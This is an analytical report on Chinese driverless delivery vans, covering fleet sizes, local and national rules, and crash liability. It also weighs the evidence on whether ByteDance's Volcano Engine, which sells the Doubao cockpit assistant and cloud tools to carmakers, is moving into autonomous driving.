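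These totals are not directly comparable. Zelos counts vehicles that use its driving system, including some that other companies build. Janson (2026) reports in *九识联手易咖智车造无人车！首批2000台启动交付，再签万台协议* that Zelos agreed in November 2026 to supply 10,000 driving kits to the vehicle maker 易咖智车, which had just begun delivering its first 2,000 vans with the system. Neolix includes vans abroad, and Rino.ai counts vehicles delivered, some of which may no longer be in use.

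Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, agreed in January 2026 to invest in Zelos and merge its own driverless vans into that company, which gave the combined fleet about 20,000 vehicles. Alibaba also has a stake in Neolix through a Hong Kong fund that joined the October funding round. TechNode's *Autonomous delivery vehicle maker Neolix raises nearly $400 million* (2026) reported that the round brought Neolix's total funding to more than 10 billion yuan. Zelos was considering a Hong Kong share sale of about $600 million, according to unnamed people cited in China Daily's *Alibaba-backed Zelos is said to plan HK IPO to raise about $600m* (2026).

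JD and Meituan have their own driverless vans, but their fleets are small. At the end of March, all companies other than Zelos and Neolix, including Rino.ai, had about 5,200 vans in total. JD also uses vans from Neolix and Rino.ai, and Meituan has invested in Zelos. Both companies have huge numbers of orders to deliver, but they rely at least partly on specialists for the driving.

New companies kept entering the field in 2026. Momenta began trials in Suzhou, QCraft teamed up with the truck division of the carmaker Chery, and Minieye partnered with the delivery arm of the ride-hailing company Didi. Zhang also mentioned ByteDance, but only as the subject of an online rumour. According to Tian Zhe (2026) in *奇瑞长安东风集体入局，无人配送是「真风口」还是「新泡沫」？*, carmakers such as Changan and Dongfeng have also joined.

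Companies are attracted by how much of the market remains, as driverless vans handle just 0.7% of China's express parcels. The brokerage Caitong Securities expects sales of more than 100,000 vans in 2026, but this looks far too high. The national fleet grew by only about 20,000 in the first half of the year, from 35,000 to 55,000, so companies would have to sell about four times as many in the second half to meet the forecast.

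A newcomer would also start with far less driving data. Neolix's vans had driven more than 260 million kilometres by October 2026, and Zelos's had driven 250 million by September, according to Leiphone's *从一台车出发到三百城，九识成为城市治理的「运力底座」* (2026).

### Who lets the vans on the road

Local governments decide which vans may use their roads. In Beijing, a joint working group runs the trials. The city's economy and information technology bureau sets the technical requirements, and the traffic police design the vans' number plates. In Nanchang, the postal regulator wrote the rules with the transport bureau and the police, and issued the first 147 plates in 2025. By September 2026, more than 200 cities had opened some roads to them.

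A van approved in one city may not be legal in another. Beijing's trial rules, which predate the national standard, limit a delivery vehicle to 3 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.7 metres high. A vehicle within those limits takes up at most 5.6 cubic metres, which is less than the cargo space of an X6. Beijing also tests vans before allowing them to make deliveries. The city's test methods, *北京市无人配送车能力评估内容与方法（试行）*, require examiners to record when the system was driving, what it detected around it and what any remote operator did.

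The Ministry of Public Security's standard GA/T 2388-2026, in force since 1 July 2026, was meant to make the rules more uniform. The courier-industry essay gives these limits for low-speed delivery vans:

| Road | Limit |
|---|---|
| Closed sites | May operate around the clock |
| Side roads and non-motor lanes | 20 km/h |
| Main roads | 30 km/h |
| Urban expressways, elevated roads and motorways | Banned |

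The Qingdao vans' top speed of 45 kilometres an hour therefore exceeds these limits. New vans must also pass a crash test and have special plates, compulsory insurance and a tamper-proof data recorder. Operators have until August 2027 to bring existing vans up to standard.

But the standard is only a recommendation. Huang Wanqiong (2026) explains in *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？相关领域法律空白亟待填补* that police can use it to judge whether a van is being run properly, but not as the legal basis for a fine. Zhang's claim in September that the standard had ended separate rules for each city seems premature. Two months later, an industry official told Economic Daily that each place still had its own policy on road access and that this was the right approach. The newspaper also reported that China still lacked uniform rules on vehicle safety and on how the vans should mix with other traffic.

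Huang attributes much of the difficulty to the vans' legal status. Under the wording of the current traffic law, a powered, wheeled vehicle that carries goods on the road is a motor vehicle. Motor vehicles need a licensed driver, but these vans are designed to operate without one. The draft traffic law would not resolve this.

### Who pays after a crash

In practice, the victim seeks compensation from the company operating the van. A traffic police officer in Jiangxi province told Huang that the operator should pay first, whether the cause was the software, a sensor or a remote worker, and could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. According to the courier-industry essay, the new standard makes the operator responsible if the system was working normally. The operator shares responsibility with the manufacturer if the system failed to recognise something or made a bad decision.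 The standard is only recommended and cannot bind a court, so a judge might divide responsibility differently.

Recorded data should make it easier to establish what happened. Huang reports that vans must save at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure and keep the data for a year, while the essay says it must be kept for at least 30 days. With a 30-day minimum, the data could already be deleted when someone makes a claim two months after a crash.

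Criminal responsibility is less clear. Guo Lei, a lawyer interviewed by Huang, thinks prosecutors would struggle to apply the usual traffic offence because no human was driving. They could more easily charge managers with causing a workplace accident if those managers knowingly put a dangerous system on the road. It is unclear whether a remote monitor who sees a collision coming and fails to brake has committed a crime. By July 2026, no criminal case over a delivery van crash had been reported in China.

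At least one driverless van has crashed without proper insurance. In June 2026, a Neolix van rear-ended a Tesla in Qingdao, and the police found the van entirely at fault for following too closely. The van's public liability policy did not cover accidents on public roads, and it insured less than the 5 million yuan the city required. Sellers in Juye include third-party insurance in the monthly fee, so not every Neolix van has this gap, but a victim cannot tell which vans are properly covered.

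The authorities have stopped vans even when there was no crash. In May 2026 police in Jiangxi impounded a driverless parcel van on a national highway because it was unregistered, had a homemade number plate and had left its approved type of route. The van had a report from a national testing centre showing that it could drive itself and avoid obstacles under set conditions. A month earlier, citing recent safety events, three ministries had ordered local authorities nationwide to check their tests of all kinds of self-driving vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

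Shenzhen received 60 complaints about delivery vans in July 2026, mainly over parking. The vans can't use car parking spaces and aren't allowed to stop at the kerb as freely as bicycles, so they end up on pavements and in front of shops. That month, 91.8% of operations complied with the rules. The industry association did not break down the rest, but Zhang suspects that most involved vans leaving their registered routes, driving at the wrong speed or running at banned times. If so, better driving software would solve only part of the problem, because dispatchers choose the routes and times.

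## ByteDance's business with carmakers and its earlier denials

ByteDance has no publicly known delivery vans, but since 2020 it has sold services to carmakers. It formed a team for internet-connected cars that September, according to Abigail's *ByteDance makes foray into automotive cloud field*. The team's platform brought ByteDance's videos and a synthetic voice to car screens, and the carmakers Geely and Changan agreed to install it.

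Volcano Engine put its full range of 78 cloud services on sale in late 2021. By then its customers included the carmaker NIO, the van maker SAIC Maxus and the self-driving company QCraft, according to *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field* (Gabriella, 2021). ByteDance had also invested in QCraft, which moved into driverless delivery in 2026. If ByteDance has kept its stake, it has a financial interest in driverless delivery even if it doesn't operate any vans itself.

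### The assistant in the cockpit

Volcano Engine launched two cockpit products on 24 April 2026, the first day of the Beijing auto show. Huanqiu describes them in *火山引擎发布新一代汽车AI解决方案,一个AI大脑深度联动整车* (2026). One is a kit that carmakers can buy in parts. They can license the Doubao model and build their own assistant on it, or take ready-made software for conversation, planning and memory. The other, the Doubao cockpit assistant, is a finished product that connects to the Doubao phone app. Volcano Engine said this assistant would be in a production car by the end of the year.

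Older assistants sorted each request into a category, such as navigation or air conditioning, and passed it to a separate program. In the new design, one model plans the whole task and calls the functions it needs. SAIC's Roewe M7 showed an early form of this in 2025. Zhang Xinyue (2025) wrote that when a parent asked for help getting a child to sleep, the car adjusted the temperature, fan and volume, closed the windows and played a story.

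Volcano Engine says the new model also connects to the driver-assistance functions. If a driver asked the assistant to change lanes, for example, it would pass the request to the driving system, which would still have to check whether the lane was clear. Similarly, according to Huxiu's essay, the assistant may understand a passenger who says "drive faster," but it can't bypass traffic rules or the car's safety systems.

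Carmakers can also get Doubao through other suppliers. China Daily's *Visteon, ByteDance launch AI-powered smart cockpit solution* (2025) reported that Visteon, a car electronics maker, has combined Doubao with its own cockpit computer.

At the Beijing launch, Tan Dai of Volcano Engine said that Doubao was in more than 7 million cars, across more than 50 brands and 145 models, and handled over 30 million requests and other interactions a day in them. These are the company's own figures, but about four interactions per car is believable for a voice assistant. BGR's *China's Bytedance AI Is Already Inside 7 Million Cars* also cited the company for the numbers of brands and models, but described the 50 brands as 50 manufacturers. The number of manufacturers is probably lower, since SAIC alone showed Doubao in a Roewe and in cars from its joint ventures with Audi and Volkswagen. Tan also claimed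 to work with "100%" of mainstream carmakers, but that figure depends on which carmakers count as mainstream.

### How a carmaker uses the driving-data tools

Volcano Engine's other main product for carmakers is a set of cloud tools for developing driving systems. GII, which sells market research, describes this development as a loop in which cars collect data, engineers process it and train a new model, and the carmaker sends the model back to the cars. The tools cover the middle of the loop, from storage to evaluation, according to Huxiu.

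In a made-up example, a carmaker's driver-assistance system brakes too late behind cargo tricycles with long pipes sticking out at the back. The work might divide like this:

| Step | Volcano Engine's part | The carmaker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | None | Has its cars save and upload clips of late braking |
| Storage and analysis | Servers and search tools | Decides which clips it needs |
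| Labelling | Software that outlines the tricycle in each image | Sets the rules, such as whether the pipes count as part of the tricycle |
| Training | Chips and training software | Provides its own driving model |
| Simulation | Tools that run the new model through recorded or generated scenes | Chooses the scenes |
| Evaluation | Tools that compare the new version with the old one | Decides whether the new version is good enough |
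| Release | None | Tests it on the road, updates customers' cars and deals with any faults |

A carmaker would rent this equipment because of the amount of data involved. If 100,000 cars each uploaded one 10-second clip a day, the carmaker would receive about 278 hours of driving a day. In about 50 days it would have 14,000 hours, as much as Wayve used to train GAIA-2. If each car had seven cameras recording 12 frames a second, each day's clips would contain 84 million images.

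DeepRoute.ai, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, announced a partnership with Volcano Engine in *DeepRoute.ai and Volcano Engine Partner to Accelerate AI-Driven Vehicle Innovation* (2025). Volcano Engine would provide computing power to train DeepRoute's VLA model. DeepRoute kept its own data system and algorithm design, which its chief executive, Maxwell Zhou, called "our core strength".

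The division is less clear in simulation, where the supplier's tools also affect what the driving model learns. ByteDance got its simulation technology for cars from QCraft in 2021, but it could now supply more of this technology itself. Huxiu says Volcano Engine has used Seedance 2.0, an earlier version of Seed's video generator, to demonstrate artificial scenes of extreme weather and collisions. Demand for such material is growing. GII puts the share of artificial data at 50–60% in 2025, up from 20–30% in 2023.

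A driving world model from Seed would fit here, as a better simulator for Volcano Engine to sell to carmakers.

Some of ByteDance's contracts already extend to driving. Chen reported that ByteDance expanded an agreement with Mercedes-Benz in September 2025 to cover AI and data services for driver assistance, cockpits, research and customer operations. These services could be cloud tools, which Volcano Engine was already selling, so the agreement does not show that ByteDance supplies any of the software that drives a Mercedes.

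### Why an installed assistant does not supply driving data

Doubao is in 7 million cars, but most of these connections are for speech, entertainment, navigation and other services, according to Huxiu's essay. This is the main reason the figure is not a count of cars that send driving data to ByteDance. A request to turn up the heating, for example, contains nothing about the road or how the driver steered and braked.

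A carmaker can buy its cockpit and driving systems from different companies, and it decides what data its cars upload and who receives it. It has good reason to keep the driving data because it needs the data to improve its own system. In a 2024 market report, GII listed BYD, Geely, XPeng and four other carmakers as having their own data loops.

Connecting the assistant to the driving system doesn't change this by itself. To pass on a lane-change request, Doubao needs to send a command and receive a signal showing whether the car carried it out, but it doesn't need the camera footage.

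Some cockpit features use pictures of the road. Zhang Xinyue reported that Dongfeng's eπ 007 can turn dashcam footage into artistic images for social media. Even if ByteDance received these pictures, they would come without steering and pedal records, and most owners would choose scenic views rather than near misses.

In April 2026 BMW's Chinese digital subsidiary signed an agreement with Volcano Engine on AI for content, customer interaction and data. According to BMW Group (2026), the data work is meant to improve customers' experience of sales, marketing and service. A partnership that covers data therefore may not include driving data. To get driving data, ByteDance would need a carmaker's explicit agreement or its own vehicles.

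### Seres, Saidou and the AIVA brand

ByteDance's closest known partnership with a car brand grew out of Landian, a failing budget brand owned by Seres, which also makes AITO cars with Huawei. Landian delivered only 472 cars in China in April 2026, according to VOI's *ByteDance Denies Making a TikTok Car* (2026). In February, Seres had agreed with the government of Shapingba, a district of Chongqing, to restructure Landian and bring in outside investors. The investors put in about 6.67 billion yuan, and the restructured company changed its name to Saidou on 29 May.

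Some media concluded that Saidou was Doubao's car brand because "Sai" is the first syllable of Seres's Chinese name and "dou" appears in Doubao. ByteDance denied this on 6 June and said it had no shares in the company.

The published shareholdings are consistent with that. Wang Zhen reported for Jiemian in *赛豆科技为首车上市扩招铺店* (2026) that an investment company owned by the district holds about 34.5% and Seres holds 32.96%. The battery maker CATL holds about 9.89%, according to 汽车行业关注's *又一新品牌！赛豆科技首车亮相* (2026). That leaves about 23% for other investors, so the main evidence that ByteDance isn't among them is its own statement.

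Saidou presented its new brand, AIVA, on 9 June, three days after the denial. AIVA said it would work with Volcano Engine to "jointly define, design, and develop a new generation of AI vehicles", according to Media OutReach Newswire's *AIVA Launches a Pioneering, New Model for AI Vehicle Industry* (2026). The only ByteDance contributions named in the announcement are the Doubao model and the cockpit, although the wording suggests that ByteDance was helping to develop a whole car. Carmakers seem to use such language freely. Dongfeng had announced in the spring that it would define the next generation of "AI cars" with Volcano Engine (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

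IT Home's *赛豆科技首款量产车AIVA ME7官宣9月28日亮相法国巴黎* (2026) gives the official division of work. Saidou runs the brand and develops the products, Seres supports it in manufacturing and engineering, CATL provides the battery technology, and Volcano Engine provides Doubao and the cockpit. DeepRoute supplies the driver assistance. Since DeepRoute rents computing power from Volcano Engine, ByteDance may also earn a little from the car's driving system without having designed it.

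AIVA's choice of DeepRoute is good evidence that ByteDance had no driving system ready to sell, because such a close partner would have been an obvious first customer. It is much weaker evidence about ByteDance's later plans, because carmakers choose such suppliers long before a car goes on sale, and the project 36Kr described in July was still in early preparation.

AIVA's first model, the ME7, is a five-seat SUV almost 5 metres long. In August a blogger posted photographs of a disguised ME7 being tested in hot weather in Turpan, Xinjiang. AIVA showed the car publicly on 28 September at a château in the Paris area. EV世纪's *AIVA ME7登陆登陆工信部新车申报目录，预计售价20-25万* (2026) reports that the ME7 appeared in the industry ministry's list of new-car applications on 16 October, and mentions a widely guessed price of 200,000 to 250,000 yuan.

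A showroom in Chongqing was due to open on 25 October, with cars on display but no test drives. Wang Zhen reported that AIVA expected to start taking orders in early 2027. News searches from 1 November onwards found nothing newer, so the ME7 was probably still not on sale in early December. AIVA had promised a debut in 2026 and kept that promise with the Paris event.

Wang Zhen also found that Saidou was recruiting, including for a few autonomous driving posts in Shanghai. A brand that buys its driver assistance still needs engineers to fit it to the car and test it, so these posts aren't evidence that Saidou or ByteDance is building a replacement.

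### Rumours and answers from 2021 to June 2026

On 27 September 2021, 36Kr published the earliest report connecting ByteDance with driverless freight. According to 36Kr, ByteDance had started a cloud business for the car industry and was discussing a "smart driving cloud" with car start-ups and self-driving freight companies. ByteDance declined to comment, Zhang Yushuo (2021) reported in *TikTok Operator ByteDance Declines to Comment on Its Reported Entry*.

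The 2021 report described the freight companies as possible customers or partners for cloud services. In 2026, 36Kr claimed that Volcano Engine's car line would handle unmanned logistics. This could be the same idea, with ByteDance selling tools to companies that run driverless vehicles. But the 2026 claim also involves Seed's world model team, which didn't exist in 2021, so the plan may have grown.

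The table gives ByteDance's answers to this and other rumours. The cockpit deal with SAIC is placed approximately because the Automotive World report on it is undated. Gasgoo's *ByteDance denies plans to manufacture vehicles or launch an automotive brand* gives the June 2026 statement in enough detail to separate its points.

| Date | Rumour or news | ByteDance's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
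| Before September 2021 | It had entered cloud computing | It had not launched public cloud products | Zhang Yushuo |
| 28 September 2021 | It had started an automotive cloud business | No comment | Zhang Yushuo |
| July 2025 | Volcano Engine was preparing a "Doubao car" | The claim was unfounded, and Volcano Engine did not develop autonomous-driving products | Chen |
| Undated | It was developing an AI cockpit with SAIC | It had no broader ambitions related to autonomous driving | Automotive World |
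| 7 January 2026 | It was developing cars jointly with carmakers | This was untrue, and it had no plans to make cars | Chen |
| 6 June 2026 | Saidou was a Doubao car brand | It had no plans to make cars or launch a car brand, and no shares in Saidou | Gasgoo |

Only the July 2025 and SAIC answers deal with driving systems. Automotive World paraphrases the SAIC denial without quoting ByteDance, so it is hard to tell how much the company ruled out. The July 2025 answer is clearer because it distinguishes training platforms from autonomous-driving products. ByteDance's reply to 36Kr a year later was similar.

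The two denials from early 2026 are about making cars. In the January denial, quoted by TechNode, a spokesperson said the company had "no plans to manufacture vehicles". A company can supply an entire driving system without manufacturing a vehicle, as DeepRoute does, so neither denial is evidence that ByteDance had ruled out autonomous driving.

In June, ByteDance also said that its work with the car industry focused on services such as the Doubao model and smart cockpits, according to TechNode's *ByteDance says it has no plans to build cars* (2026). "Focused on" does not rule out other work, including the training platforms that Volcano Engine had described a year earlier.

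### What ByteDance did after the denials

ByteDance initially said only that it had not launched any public cloud services, and by December 2021 it had launched 78. Its denial may have been accurate at the time, but anyone who took it to rule out future services would have been wrong. The automotive cloud report, on which ByteDance had refused to comment, also proved broadly right, though there has been no public sign of a deal with a self-driving freight company.

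ByteDance's denials about making cars have been accurate so far. In June 2021 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the connected-car team that the company was "not making cars", and by December 2026 it had neither a factory nor a car brand. The July 2025 statement also remains accurate, since no driving product from Volcano Engine has become public.

In January 2026, ByteDance said it was untrue that it was developing cars jointly with carmakers. In June, the car brand AIVA used almost the same words to describe their partnership, presenting Volcano Engine as its joint developer. Both statements can be correct if ByteDance meant that it would not design or manufacture the vehicle itself. The denial still looks weaker in hindsight, because a reader who took it at face value would hardly have expected such a partnership.

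ByteDance's July 2026 reply is about its plans, as were its denials of car-making but not its early cloud denial, so it is stronger than a statement that "we have not launched a driving product". But by December, the two car-making denials from 2026 had held for less than a year, and a new car or driving system usually takes longer than that to develop. Their record so far is therefore only a modest reason to believe the July reply.

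## The arguments over whether ByteDance would enter driving

ByteDance leads China's market for AI in car cockpits, but the market is small. Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC valued it at 710 million yuan for the first half of 2026, excluding screens and chips. IDC gave ByteDance's Volcano Engine a 45% share, or about 320 million yuan. The columnist Wei Xi (2026), in *字节凶猛*, cites The Information's figure of about $200 billion for ByteDance's 2025 revenue. At that rate, cockpit AI brings in roughly 0.05% of the company's revenue.

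Zimubang wrote in September that ByteDance could supply carmakers with cloud models or even develop their whole driving system, and expected this to bring in much higher sales and profits than the assistant. 36Kr also based its case for entry on data for robots, a better link between cockpit and driving, and ByteDance's resources.

### One supplier for cockpit and driving

36Kr argued that assisted driving would complete what ByteDance has begun in the cockpit. It reported that Seres let Volcano Engine lead development of its new cockpit and put in at least 100 million yuan. Volcano Engine also had Nvidia customise a chip for a separate box that runs the cockpit model in the car.

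Integrating a car's assistant with its driving system can make the assistant more useful. Suppose a passenger says, "Stop just past the pharmacy." The assistant can interpret the request, but the driving system has the cameras needed to find the pharmacy and must determine whether the car may stop there. A company that builds both can let them share camera data. If two companies build them, they have to agree in advance which messages the systems will exchange, and those messages may not cover a request like this.

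Better integration is only a weak reason for ByteDance to build a driving system, because a carmaker can connect Doubao to its own. Tesla has put Doubao in its Chinese cars for conversation, storytelling and English practice, as Xinhua reported in *Tesla integrates Chinese Doubao AI model for in-vehicle systems* (2026), while keeping its own driving system. The assistant also works with the navigation, according to Gasgoo's *Volcengine's Liu Xinlong* (2026).

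### Whether driving data would help robots

Robot makers are short of recordings of machines acting in the real world, and vehicles produce them all day. Maxwell Zhou, who runs DeepRoute, told the National Business Daily that big technology companies enter driving to get into physical AI, not to earn licence fees. Liu reported that Zhou said only cars can supply so much data that includes the machine's actions. Zhou has a commercial interest in this view because he sells driving systems, but vehicle logs do include those actions.

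ByteDance wouldn't need a big fleet to collect a useful amount of driving video. A delivery van that covers 33 kilometres a day at 30 kilometres an hour drives for a little over an hour. A hundred vans would record about 110 hours a day, and in about four months they would reach the 14,000 hours that Wayve used for GAIA-2. At the usual 2,500 yuan a month per van, that would cost around 1 million yuan, plus extra cameras and staff. The recordings would be less varied than Wayve's, because the vans would repeat the same routes.

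It is less clear how much of this would help a robot. The usual example is Tesla, which makes both cars and the Optimus robot. NetEase Tech quotes Elon Musk as saying that perception, world modelling and motion planning all carry over directly, and that Optimus would be an order of magnitude harder to develop without Tesla's driving software. Musk has a commercial interest in this claim, and the quotation includes no measurements to support it. Researchers could test it fairly by training the same robot model with and without driving data and comparing how often it completes a task.

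Some skills should transfer from driving to warehouse robots. A robot crossing a warehouse also has to judge distances and predict where people will walk, and its engineers can reuse the tools they built for storing data and running simulations. But safe driving means avoiding contact with objects, so no amount of safe driving data shows how hard to grip a parcel or what to do when it slips.

Recent work on combining driving and robot data leaves the question open. Xiaomi's 2026 world model learned from general, driving and robot video, but its collision and road-test results were for driving, so they don't show what a robot would gain. Chen Long, a driving scientist at Xiaomi, was leaving in September to found a company that combines the two kinds of data, according to *雷军招来的90后AI天才，又一位将离开小米* (2026), an essay on Huxiu. The company plans to start with spatial understanding, such as working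 out 3D positions from flat images, which is where driving data seems most likely to help.

ByteDance also has a more direct source of robot data. It has built more than 1,000 logistics robots, mainly to sort and move goods in warehouses for Douyin's online shopping business, according to *字节跳动招人，入局具身智能* (2026), a column on TMTPost. Seed can record machines handling parcels there without operating vans. Another possible motive for the vans is carrying goods from the warehouses to courier depots, though none of 36Kr's sources mentioned this.

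### Money, chips and staff

An industry source told 36Kr that ByteDance has the money, chips and people to start late and still overtake its rivals. ByteDance plainly has the money. NetEase Tech reported that Momenta's Cao Xudong puts the total cost of large-scale level 4 driving at around $10 billion or more, and Zimubang reported that ByteDance has just borrowed $29.6 billion from a group of nearly 30 banks.

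But a driving project would compete for chips with work that matters more to ByteDance. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, has admitted that Seed's language model is falling further behind the leading foreign ones. Seed was reportedly considering a model with 5 trillion parameters, in addition to its expensive world model. More chips also wouldn't supply the traffic data that ByteDance lacks.

The staffing argument weakened in October. On the 26th, Red Star News's *接近字节人士：核心AI研发负责人周畅没有离职* (2026) cited a person close to ByteDance who said that Zhou Chang had not left. Five days later, ifeng Tech's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed a Z Finance report that he had left to found a physical AI company, with backing from a leading dollar fund. ByteDance had not commented on the Z Finance report. Zhou's responsibilities had already shrunk in the second half of the year, and Zeng Yan, who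 specialises in video understanding and generation, had taken over more of them.

If Zhou has left, the project 36Kr described has lost its leader, and ByteDance has a new competitor for the same engineers. Other specialists are also starting companies. Wang Naiyan, who led Xiaomi's level 3 work, left in September to found a robotics firm.

### What stands in the way

Huxiu's essay pointed out that in July ByteDance had no publicly known test fleet, complete driving system or contract to supply one for a production car. An early project would have none of these, so their absence shows how far ByteDance was from a product but is little evidence of its intentions. 36Kr's source thought ByteDance could fill the engineering gap by hiring. That would help with the software, but it wouldn't give ByteDance a test fleet or a safety record.

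Carmakers' reluctance to share driving data is a bigger obstacle to a passenger-car system than to delivery vans, because ByteDance could collect data from its own vans. It could also seek data from a company it has invested in. Liu reported that ByteDance put more than $25 million into QCraft in 2021. Tencent also bought a stake in Neolix in February 2026. A minority stake doesn't give the investor a right to the company's data, but it might make an agreement easier.

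Entering driving would also put ByteDance in conflict with its own customers. A carmaker that trains its driving system on Volcano Engine's servers keeps its road footage there. If Seed began building a rival system, the carmaker would want proof that nobody at Seed could see that footage. DeepRoute would be in an even more awkward position, because it would be renting computing power from a company bidding for the same contracts.

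Huawei's success shows that carmakers will accept a powerful outside supplier if its system helps them sell cars, as Huxiu concedes in its essay. Seres, ByteDance's closest partner in the industry, already makes cars with Huawei. But ByteDance would be asking carmakers to trust it without a finished product, which Huawei had when it won them over. Delivery vans would cause less conflict with carmakers, but still some, because Changan and Dongfeng, which have both worked with ByteDance on cockpits, have entered that market.

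Accident liability affects the choice of product. At Xiaomi, Wang's level 3 system lost an internal contest to a level 2 system, and the level 3 project also faced uncertainty over policy and crash liability. ByteDance could avoid much of this risk by selling level 2 assistance, which leaves the driver responsible. A driverless van has no driver to hold responsible, and even if a courier company operated it, that company could try to recover its costs from ByteDance.

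### The comparison with Baidu's Apollo

In its essay, Huxiu asks whether ByteDance is trying to repeat Apollo, the driving platform that the search company Baidu opened to the car industry in July 2017. Baidu released some of the code for free, and its executive Lu Qi called Apollo the car industry's Android, after Google's phone system. More than 1,300 organisations downloaded the code in less than two months.

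Android works on many phones because the software can hide the differences between them. But driving software depends on where the cameras are, how the brakes respond and which chip the car uses, so engineers usually have to recalibrate and retest it for each model. Carmakers that downloaded Baidu's code also didn't have to send anything back, so Baidu could have thousands of users and still receive little of the road data it needed.

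Baidu made this harder by competing with its users. It wanted to be a neutral platform, but it also sold maps and driving systems and ran its own robotaxis. It then founded a car company with Geely. The company sold cars under the name Jiyue and fell into crisis in 2024. A car brand can fail because of its prices or funding, so Jiyue is weak evidence about the quality of Apollo's software, though it does show how expensive it can be to build a car as a showcase.

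Huxiu's essay traces the retreat through Baidu's financial results:

| Results | What Baidu reported under driving |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | Level 4 tests, robotaxis, the car venture with Geely, driving systems for more than ten carmakers, and in-car voice software |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Driver assistance, automated parking, detailed maps and robotaxis |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Robotaxi rides and new cities |
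| Full year 2025 | A section titled "Robotaxi" |

Baidu's robotaxis gave 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, they were in 27 cities and had given more than 22 million rides in total. Baidu still updates the open platform and sells some products to carmakers, but its strongest driving business is robotaxis, where it controls the vehicles and keeps all the data.

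The comparison with Baidu holds for data. If ByteDance wants to improve a driving model with recordings from many carmakers, it will face the same suspicion as Baidu. Most large carmakers also have more in-house driving expertise now than they did in 2017.

The history of Baidu's Apollo is a poor argument against ByteDance's existing car business. Baidu gave away code in the hope of getting data and influence, whereas ByteDance's Volcano Engine charges for computing and software and can make money even if the carmaker keeps every recording. Baidu also started with the driving system and expanded into the cockpit, while ByteDance started with the cockpit and the cloud. If anything, Apollo's history is an argument for running vans, because Baidu solved its data problem by operating its own vehicles.

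### The case that there is no driving strategy

A simpler explanation is that outsiders have combined Seed's research on world models and robots with Volcano Engine's sale of cloud services to carmakers, and inferred a plan to enter driving. Huxiu called this view entirely defensible in its July essay, despite the headline about rebuilding Apollo.

ByteDance's public account of its work fits that view. *Multimodal Interaction & World Model*, a ByteDance Seed team's page, describes the team's goal as human-level understanding and interaction, and links this to assistant products. In September Liu Xinlong, who heads AI solutions for carmakers at Volcano Engine, gave a talk on how carmakers can use AI. His examples were office work, cockpit assistants, 3D avatars and designs for car wraps, according to Gasgoo. He also mentioned tools for developing in-vehicle software, but Gasgoo's report names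 no driving system.

Wei found that Seed had 257 openings on 5 October, including posts for engineers to work on robot hands, gearboxes and wiring, and for a product manager for mass-produced hardware. Wei concluded that Seed was building its own robot. This strengthens the case that ByteDance's physical AI research is about robots, not cars. The talks and job offers that 36Kr reported are harder to explain this way, although a robotics team or a cloud business might also want driving specialists.

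### The three signs by December 2026

Huxiu's essay listed three signs to watch for over the following one to three months, a period that ended in mid-October. The clearest new evidence came two weeks later, when ifeng Tech's *字节跳动加码具身智能：火山引擎招聘端到端规控与智驾路测专家* (2026) found two new kinds of job at Volcano Engine. The company may have posted the jobs before the period ended, so the article's later date matters little.

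In its essay, Huxiu looked for signs that ByteDance was hiring people to lead driving work in perception, planning and control, and closed-loop simulation. One of the October job posts was for an expert in planning and control. Candidates needed at least three years' experience of this work in autonomous driving and had to have helped bring a driving system based on a single neural network into mass production. The expert would deploy a VLA model on a physical machine and test it.

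This post partly matches the sign. It is much closer to building a driving system than the cloud and sales posts Liu found in July. But its title includes "embodied intelligence", so the machine could be a robot, and three years' experience suggests a senior engineer more than a department head.

The other post was for someone to work with safety staff on road tests of "L2+" smart driving functions based on a VLA model. "L2+" is an industry label for advanced level 2 systems. The tests would cover motorways, city streets, traffic jams and parking, and the results would go back to the developers.

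A household robot does not need a motorway test, and the national standard bars low-speed delivery vans from motorways. The post therefore points to driver assistance, most likely in passenger cars, which 36Kr had suggested only in its own analysis. The post is the strongest public evidence so far that ByteDance is working on a driving system. It also fits badly with the July denial, because it uses the same term, "smart driving".

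Other explanations are possible. Volcano Engine might test a customer's system, or build one to demonstrate its cloud tools. ByteDance might regard its own system as research until it decides to sell it. An advertisement doesn't show that anyone has been hired or that a car is on the road, and there is still no public report of a ByteDance test fleet or safety drivers. The AIVA ME7 has been on the road, but DeepRoute supplies its driver assistance. The second sign has not appeared, though ByteDance was evidently recruiting for it.

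In its essay, Huxiu wanted to see a carmaker connect Doubao to navigation, vehicle controls or driving functions, and let ByteDance train its models on the data sent back. The first part is happening. SAIC's Roewe Jiayue 07 is the first car with the full Doubao cockpit assistant, which reads hundreds of vehicle signals and can control navigation and other functions, Gasgoo reported. Roewe says the car has more than 40,000 advance orders.

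No carmaker has publicly agreed to the second part, and Gasgoo's report mentions no driving data going from the Roewe to ByteDance.
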